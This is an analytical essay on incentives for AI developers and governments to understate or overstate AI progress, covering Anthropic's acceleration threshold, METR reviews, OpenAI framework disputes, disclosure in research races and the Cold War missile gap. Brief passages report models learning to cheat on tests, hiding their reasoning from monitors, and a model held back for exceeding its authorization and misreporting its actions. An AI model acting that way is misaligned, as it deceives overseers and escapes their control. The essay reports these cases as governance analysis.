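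In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's decision to keep that model at safety level three "non-trivial", and noted that the company expected in practice to treat later models as level four for autonomy. Anthropic kept the next model, Opus 4.6, at level three too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but thought the process behind it was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

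### Three statements in September 2026

Anthropic described the pace of its progress three times in September 2026, and the descriptions sound hard to reconcile. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. On 17 September, the company published its index of automated research, in which Claude led 26 per cent of the work. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 5.5 and reported in the system card that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI.

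Amodei gave no figure for "drastically". According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. At 1.5 times, a year's progress takes eight months. Many people would call that drastic, though it is well short of doubling. Amodei was also describing a change over about three months, while the card covered a sustained one.

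The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. One level down, it "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

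Suppose the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads takes no time, Claude collaborates on another 64 per cent, and people do the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed. If collaboration makes work 1.3 times as fast, the whole takes 59 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.7. If collaboration makes work twice as fast, the speed-up is 2.4. The speed-up reaches the threshold of 2 when collaboration makes work 1.6 times as fast. The index is therefore consistent with a speed-up above or below the threshold, even before allowing for experiments that have to wait for computing power. The index is also rough. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

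So all three statements can be true. But someone who read only the essay would probably have guessed a higher speed-up than someone who read only the card, and Anthropic's private evidence suggests that the higher guess would have been closer.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which Anthropic showed to METR. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

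In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had been firmer in July, writing in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration and was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers.

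The public August wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out the doubt the company had expressed in private. That omission was selective disclosure about the quantity that triggers Anthropic's duties. Of all the evidence about developers' statements on their own progress, this comes closest to a documented understatement, because the public claim can be compared with a private estimate from the same month. The gap was small, though, and Anthropic itself gave METR the private estimate.

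METR also studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks, and its findings made the card's conclusion look less secure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

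Four details decide whether 1.9 crosses a threshold of 2.

- The interval contains 2, so the answer depends on whether Anthropic must prove a crossing or rule one out.
- METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If progress has gained 0.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the gain, AI alone accounts for a speed of about 1.7. Whether that matters depends on whether AI has to cause the entire doubling or only most of it.
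- The baseline should predate any large contribution from AI. If AI had already raised the earlier pace by 10 per cent, the true ratio would be about 2.1.
- The scores cover well-specified tasks, and the policy refers to overall capabilities, which may be improving more slowly.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She reports that Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's policy covers a pace the company expects as well as one it has observed, and by then there was little difference between saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold and expecting to meet it.

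Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company says the cuts protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

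### What each document was for

Amodei wrote his essay to persuade companies and governments to slow down, and a dramatic account of how fast AI was advancing helped his case. It also suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

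Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic presented the index as information for a public debating whether AI development should slow down. By saying that Claude's share of the work had risen from under 1 per cent in February, the company conveyed rapid change without committing itself to any particular speed.

The system card accompanied a product that Anthropic wanted to release under its own policy. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches the acceleration threshold. Declaring early that it had reached the threshold would have brought those deadlines forward. The three audiences gave Anthropic the incentives that the two-audience model predicts, but they restrained it less than if it had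 addressed them all in a single statement, because it used separate documents with separate measures.

The pattern is consistent with a motive to understate in the card, but it doesn't prove there was one. METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. They had no duties to avoid, yet their estimates were lower than Anthropic's. A cautious researcher at Anthropic could have reached the card's conclusion honestly, especially since the evidence for a higher figure came partly from models that finished training in September and October.

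### Disputed classifications

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that the release violated SB 53. Fortune reported that the group did not dispute the rating but alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with that rating, to prevent the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work on its own initiative, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

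OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model could not work independently for long periods, though it had tested this only indirectly. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

If OpenAI's reading is right, its framework contained a second threshold, for autonomy, that outsiders had not noticed, and OpenAI also judged whether the model had crossed it. The company could more easily give the model a high cyber rating because much of what that rating required depended on autonomy. The case shows that a developer can reduce the burden of a high rating by interpreting what the rating requires, though it doesn't show that OpenAI underrated the model's autonomy. SB 53 gives developers a reason to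 write frameworks that leave room for such interpretation.

An earlier dispute concerned the word "frontier". In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That description was defensible, since OpenAI had stronger models. But publishing system cards was voluntary, and OpenAI itself chose the definition that exempted the model.

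### Ratings higher than the evidence required

Developers have also rated models as more dangerous than they could prove. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September Astra became the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical in cybersecurity.

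Because of the Astra rating, OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, and restricted its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The version it released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. A company that cared only about avoiding duties would have looked for reasons to stay at High, and it could have found some in the definition of Critical, which does not make clear how many well-defended systems count as "many".

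The rating is weaker evidence of candour than its burden on OpenAI suggests, for two other reasons. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that Amodei cites as a reason to slow down. After that, few people would have believed a modest assessment of a stronger model. A Critical rating also advertises the model to governments and security companies, which might want the abilities that the public can't use. Even so, OpenAI's conduct shows that developers don't always report capabilities just below the threshold.

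Anthropic has required less proof to treat a model as a weapons risk than to conclude that it crosses the threshold for accelerating research, sometimes in the same document. In the July card for Opus 5, it "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities but finds that it "does not cross" the acceleration threshold. One explanation is that weapons safeguards mostly affect what a few customers can ask, while duties triggered by acceleration affect how the company does its own research. Another is that a mistake about weapons could kill people directly, whereas faster research is dangerous only through what it leads to. The second explanation is reasonable, but it is less convincing because Amodei named accelerating research as his first reason for slowing the industry down.

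### Thresholds that moved

Companies have revised their thresholds as models approached them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, three months after Opus 4.5 had prompted it to prepare for the fourth safety level. The new version put less weight on whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold and more on regular reports about overall risk. It also dropped the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind, even if competitors continued. Anthropic said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, since models had clearly come near them but it was unclear whether they had passed them. It also said that a pause by one company would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

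The timing looks suspicious, but the change would have come at the same point if the explanation were true, because nobody discovers that a threshold is ambiguous until a model comes close to it. The change also helped outsiders, because it and the regular risk reports gave METR the material to compare the public and private versions in August. But a company that no longer has to give a yes-or-no answer can stay near a threshold for longer without consequences.

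The acceleration threshold changed too. In 2025 Anthropic compared progress with the average pace from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective training compute, which combines larger computers with better algorithms. Two years of average growth in one year, roughly a thousandfold increase, would cross the threshold. By July 2026 Anthropic was comparing progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI had to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. Requiring AI to be a plausible cause makes sense, since a company that doubled its pace by buying more chips would not have shown that AI was building AI. The new baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. If the fastest sustained pace was 20 per cent above the average, progress now has to reach 2.4 times the average to count as a doubling.

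OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and instead handled it through rules on how customers use its products. It also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks, but it doesn't require the justification to be sound.

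Developers could soon have more reason to understate how fast they are moving. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Someone trying to hide his company's speed would be unlikely to propose this. If legislators adopted it, however, a developer's measured speed could determine whether its research was legal. According to 80,000 Hours, even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only estimate that the company was moving between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before.

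## Why developers keep progress from rivals

Anthropic cut much of the evidence from METR's October assessment because, it said, the details could help other developers move faster. A developer in a close race has this reason to stay quiet even when its models are nowhere near a legal or voluntary threshold. But keeping progress secret also makes it harder to attract investors and recruits, because they don't know about it.

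### What an announcement gives away

Suppose two developers are racing to build the same system. Each must make a breakthrough and then turn it into a working product. Each step takes a year on average and is equally likely to succeed on any given day. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes this as a standard way to model research races. If one developer makes the breakthrough first and keeps quiet, it has an even chance of finishing the product before its rival makes the same breakthrough. Otherwise the two are level again, and each is equally likely to win. The leader therefore wins 75 per cent of the time.

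If the leader announces the breakthrough, its chances depend on how the rival responds. The speeds in this table are illustrative.

| Rival's response | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 75% |
| Learns that the breakthrough is possible, and reaches it twice as fast | 67% |
| Works twice as fast on both steps | 56% |
| Learns the method and draws level at once | 50% |
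| Gives up | 100% |

If the announcement would either make the rival give up or reveal the method to it, the leader should announce only if the rival is more likely to give up. Investment can change this calculation. If the announcement attracts enough money to double the leader's speed, and the rival learns only that the breakthrough is possible, the leader's chance of winning rises from 75 to 83 per cent. If the rival also learns the method, the leader has to triple its speed just to keep its chance at 75 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to publish results while keeping their methods secret.

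The 2016 paper reviews earlier work on races with several stages, which found that firms try hardest when the race is close. A narrow lead is therefore riskier to announce than a wide one. The earlier work generally concluded that an early success helps both the successful firm and its rival, because the technology spreads once the firm discloses it. But that work assumed that firms could not hide a success. The 2016 paper studies when a firm would delay disclosing an intermediate result or conceal it altogether.

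In a model by Bloch and Markowitz, firms know exactly how likely they are to succeed at each stage. AI developers don't know this, and their doubts give a leader another reason to keep quiet. A rival might see an even chance that an approach can work at all, and expect success to take a year on average if it can. After a year of failure, it should lower that chance to 27 per cent, and after two years to 12 per cent. It may well give up, unless the leader announces that the approach has worked.

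Even a rumour of success can spur a competitor. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof for one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a post of the same title, OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the seven problems. "Inspired by these rumors" and by a jump in the performance of an internal model, it set AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours later.

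Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI told him that its model had not looked up user data, but he says he got no answer when he asked whether it had trained on their sessions. OpenAI may therefore have had more than a rumour about their work, though nothing public shows that it did. It might also have tried these problems soon anyway, given how much its model had improved.

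### Models that only their makers can use

Developers can also benefit from a model for months without selling it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised safety policies that focus on testing models before public release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger customers, but an AI model can cause harm, or speed up research, as soon as the developer's own staff start using it.

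In its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expected companies to deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. It also cited forecasts by companies and independent experts that AI might match or surpass human abilities by 2030. If both expectations are right, a company will use AGI for some time before the public hears of it, and will largely decide how long that period lasts.

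Internal use can also widen the gap between what exists and what outsiders know. Staff use the new model to build its successor while outsiders still judge progress by an older one. If using the new model doubles the pace of progress, a six-month release delay hides what would previously have been a year's worth of progress.

Apollo's report counts a system as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues prefer a broader definition that includes any model doing sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. Under their definition, developers still need to report on a model's internal work after releasing it.

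Their paper sorts its proposed disclosures into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. As well as test scores and autonomy, it asks whether developers have checked that a model can't fool the systems monitoring it, which uses they prohibit and roughly how many employees have access. For developers unwilling to report everything, it gives priority to these disclosures:

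- the worrying behaviours they monitor for, and how they plan to respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how

The paper recommends reports every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, but acknowledges that disclosure could intensify the race. A report might alert rivals to a new training run well before the model is released. If it showed a company moving much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to do the same. To limit these effects, the paper suggests publishing some facts after a short delay, replacing exact figures with summaries, and giving the most sensitive details only to regulators or auditors.

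Charnock and colleagues also worry that a duty to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices, since they would have to report whatever they found. Even so, they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks create a record that regulators can later use against developers. This seems too optimistic, because a record deters a false statement only if someone can eventually check it, and they accept that outsiders often can't.

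Developers are now giving some outsiders more access. METR has assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, which will have six people working inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of Apollo's two planned reports will cover internal deployment.

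### Shown but not released

According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours for signs of misaligned behaviour before letting its staff use it widely. Staff were using it widely in the later stages of its development, well before its restricted release. Anthropic published detailed test results and reported a large jump in cyber ability before the release, so it did not keep the model's abilities secret. The jump is a plausible safety reason for restricting access, but the restriction also kept a valuable research tool away from competitors.

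The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof began training on 28 August, according to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*, and OpenAI was using it on the prize problems within about five days. The company announced the proof on 8 September, 11 days after training began. On 24 November, 11 weeks later, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* still described the model behind OpenAI's proofs as unreleased. The public learned of the model quickly but still couldn't test what else it could do.

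On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results from the model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish such results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and avoid using them for marketing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and statistics on how many problems it attempted. These statistics matter because hundreds of proofs would be less impressive if the model had failed on a hundred thousand other problems.

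OpenAI said the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This helps mathematicians judge how much computing the results needed, but rivals learn little from it about how to build the model. Many of the proofs are also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This comes close to what economists call verifiable disclosure, because anyone can confirm that a Lean proof is correct without seeing the model, though they can't tell from it how much human help the model had.

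Anthropic has also shown what an unreleased model can do. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Alpöge used a research version of Claude for his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library say they have verified the proof.

### Safety, cost or competition

OpenAI says it is working to "responsibly release" its mathematics model, implying that safety is the reason for the delay. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to share the concern. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who say that AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. Daily Sabah's summary of her report gives two main worries. Rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat, and the most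 advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees want to keep future models inside the companies, while others want to stop training new ones.

The best-documented safety delay involved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held it back in late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's explanation for the delay is more credible than a general appeal to caution because it named specific faults, although customers would have disliked those faults too.

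Cost is a weaker explanation for keeping the mathematics model private. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents across all the prize problems, and they produced about 300 billion output tokens, which would cost $3 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million. But the average result in the October release needed far fewer tokens, so OpenAI could presumably charge enough to cover ordinary use. It may still lack the chips to serve millions of customers while training its next model, but it has published no figures that would settle this.

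Competition certainly affected how OpenAI shared its results. Willison reports that OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its proof, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor, Anthropic. This doesn't show that OpenAI withheld the model because of competition.

A company might withhold a powerful model from the public because it cares about safety or because it only wants an advantage. A company that only wants an advantage would probably use the model internally as fast as it could, whereas one that cares about safety would probably restrict its own use too, since, as Anthropic told Axios, keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

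The evidence that competition leads developers to keep progress from rivals is mixed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and, when it resumed, cut off the systems' internet access. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of training to improve safety. Both decisions slowed the companies' own research, so a wish to stay ahead can't easily explain them. Yet OpenAI has kept using unreleased models to produce new results. To know how much competition mattered, outsiders would need records of internal use and of what executives said when they decided on each delay.

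Developers do sometimes reveal information that could help their rivals. In November OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz called this "an excellent sign".

### Companies under export controls

Admitting progress can affect which foreign technology Chinese companies can buy. Since 2019 the United States has barred Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, from acquiring advanced components. Huawei's recent successes have led observers in China and abroad to see it as proof that China can manage without Western technology, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its individual chips were still a generation behind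 American ones.

In *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, an annotated translation of an interview with the founder, Schneider (2025) argues that Huawei and the Chinese government have "every incentive" to play down what the company can do. If American officials think Huawei is weak, they may see little harm in letting China buy more of what it needs to make chips, or in enforcing existing export controls loosely.

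Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had the opposite incentive. He was describing Huawei as a formidable competitor that had helped cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent. The Information found that claim hard to confirm. Both men stood to gain from looser controls. Huawei needs foreign inputs to make chips, so it benefits from looking harmless. Nvidia wants to sell finished chips to China, and its case for being allowed to do so is stronger if China can already make good ones. An official who heard only one of them could get a badly distorted picture of Chinese AI.

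Ren may have been telling the truth. Semafor's *Huawei chips 'one generation behind' US, CEO says* (2025) notes that his remarks largely confirmed an earlier report in The Information, which said that Huawei's chips regularly overheated. The admission also risked discouraging customers whom Huawei needed to reassure. A month earlier, Washington had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate its export controls, as AFP's *Huawei founder says chips still lag 'one generation' behind US* (2025) reports. Schneider cites a Chinese data-centre company that promptly halted an order.

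He may also have had a Chinese audience in mind. In much of the interview he pleads for patience with basic research, saying that China would never catch up with the United States without it, and that argument is more persuasive if China is behind.

Later in the interview, Ren said there was no need to worry about chips, because Huawei could combine them to match the best computing results. Schneider points out that this fits badly with Ren's earlier modesty. Both statements could still be true. If a Huawei chip did 40 per cent of the work of an American one, two and a half times as many Huawei chips could in principle match the American chips' output, using more electricity and equipment. But anyone trying to convince Washington that Huawei was weak would surely have left out the second statement. The interview shows that Ren had a motive to understate Huawei's abilities but gives little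 reason to think he did.

The dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was about money as well as chips. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report said that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers compared the figure with American developers' total budgets, which include such work.

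Some critics thought DeepSeek was hiding something. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips and couldn't talk about them because of export controls. A company that had broken those controls would have reason to understate its resources. But a low figure also advertises a developer's skill to customers and recruits, and it could provoke the US government by suggesting that the controls had failed. The figure could also be accurate for the final training run but far below what it took to develop the model. DeepSeek has not published records of its chip purchases and computing use, which could help settle the matter.

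The difference matters for forecasts of transformative AI. If $6 million covered everything needed to build a model close to the frontier, hundreds of organisations could afford to try. Far fewer could if the full cost was a hundred times higher, and DeepSeek's success would then be weaker evidence of how quickly others might catch up.

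## Why governments talk progress up

To judge how advanced Chinese AI is, American officials have to rely partly on companies with a stake in the answer, such as Huawei, Nvidia and DeepSeek. Officials also have interests of their own, and they gain different things from exaggerating their own country's progress than from exaggerating a rival's.

### One's own progress and a rival's

A government may gain prestige, attract investment and deter enemies by exaggerating its own progress. It may also get a larger budget by exaggerating a rival's progress, because legislators spend more readily on a race they could lose. Exaggerating a rival's progress can also help it argue for looser rules at home, to avoid slowing its own companies, and for export controls to slow the rival's.

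A government that warns that a rival is ahead makes its own country look weak, while one that boasts of a long lead finds it harder to ask for money. The most convenient claim is a narrow lead that could soon disappear, and American politicians often make it. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in June at which both parties supported keeping the country's lead over China.

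A story that suits governments may also be true. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

A country that exaggerates how close it is to AGI in order to deter an attack might provoke one instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if governments believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it.

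### The missile gap

The best-documented case of governments exaggerating technical progress is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That autumn it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, far more ICBMs than the United States. The United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

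The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief with a lie. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles wasn't so important: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

Some American analysts believed him. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter released in 2011, describes an internal paper from June 1959 that treated mass production as fact. The table compares the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

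| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies had based the low end of their range on the output of one missile factory and the high end on two. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM widely, because the tests continued. But that missile was huge, needed elaborate support and couldn't hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. The CIA couldn't have known about that decision, and the continued testing was the strongest evidence it had, so its forecast looks like an honest error, though a very large one.

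The Air Force is harder to judge. It shared its own list of suspected launch sites with the other agencies only after they formally asked for it. A working group then examined about 95 possible locations and confirmed only one, a test range that was already known. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a large programme would need up to half a million construction workers, who should have left plenty of traces. The Air Force answered that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was possible, since spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, but by that reasoning a failure to find launch sites could never count against the forecast.

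The Air Force benefited from a large Soviet threat, which strengthened its case for more bombers and missiles. So did the Democrats, who accused President Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defences. Their presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy, said in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Within months of taking office, he won two additions to the defence budget that raised it by more than 15 per cent. *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004) argues that Kennedy's administration kept the myth of a missile gap alive to justify the build-up.

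It is less clear whether Kennedy believed it. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody told him the facts until he was president. But the CIA's figures were too high, so nobody briefing him in 1960 could have told him that there were only four missiles. He could have learned that the CIA and the Air Force disagreed, and he chose to campaign on the more alarming view.

Some of the confusion came from comparing estimates of different things. Until January 1960, official estimates described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, then told Congress that the new ones described how many it probably would build. This was a better measure, but senators suspected a trick. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing that month, demanded to know why the administration had changed it.

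The Arms Control Association also warns that experts who assess a threat often work for firms that would profit from it. Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft led a panel that advised the CIA on Soviet missiles, and several members came from other defence contractors or the military's own missile programmes. Yet in August 1959 the panel lowered the estimate of the threat. It had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests since its previous meeting and learned of only 15, so it concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. Financial interests don't reliably predict what experts will say, at least when the experts have to explain a specific number.

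Low estimates could be self-serving too. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy forecast 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the Air Force forecast 700. The Army and Navy were much closer to the truth, but they also competed with the Air Force for money.

Better evidence settled the argument. From August 1960, American satellites photographed far more Soviet territory than spy planes had. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme that barely existed. That September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers. The State Department's text of the estimate, *Strength and Deployment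 of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also forecasts 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, a range that includes the actual figure of 91. The Air Force still dissented and expected about 250.

According to the same estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of targets in Europe. America's allies therefore faced a real danger, even though there was no missile gap.

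Secrecy delayed the public correction. Eisenhower had said there was no gap, but he didn't want to reveal the spy flights that supported him. Exaggerating Soviet strength had helped Kennedy win the election, but according to Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, he later worried that the Soviet Union and other countries might think America was as weak as he had claimed in his campaign. He had his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, give a speech describing the country's nuclear strength, and edited it line by line.

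### Is China racing to AGI?

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this was the top recommendation of 32 and that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains.

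The commission had weak evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its statement that the two countries were "neck and neck". But the statement was about critical technologies in general, with either country ahead depending on the technology, so it doesn't show that China was trying to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That may be true, but it is a reason to want AGI first, and isn't evidence of China's plans.

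Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military and could profit from a large government AI programme. The commission had a reputation for taking a hard line on China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. Both facts suggest a motive to exaggerate, or perhaps only a sincere belief that a rival as powerful as China must want the most powerful technology.

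Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing to AGI if its main aim in frontier AI is to get there faster than anyone else. By this definition, a country could invest heavily in AI and want to lead the world in it without racing to AGI. In 2025, they doubted that a race had begun.

The commission's later work partly supports their doubts. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a contest that will shape the balance of power "for decades", but the Chinese strategy it lays out is mostly to put cheap AI to work. Chinese developers release open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Chinese firms use them in factories, logistics and robotics. This strengthens an already dominant industrial base. China could gain a great deal from this plan even if nobody ever built AGI.

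China also has less computing power. The commission's November 2026 report found that the gap remained significant, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays CNBC's account. A country with fewer chips can still race from behind, but it would be odd for it to choose a race that depends on chips when it could compete on manufacturing instead.

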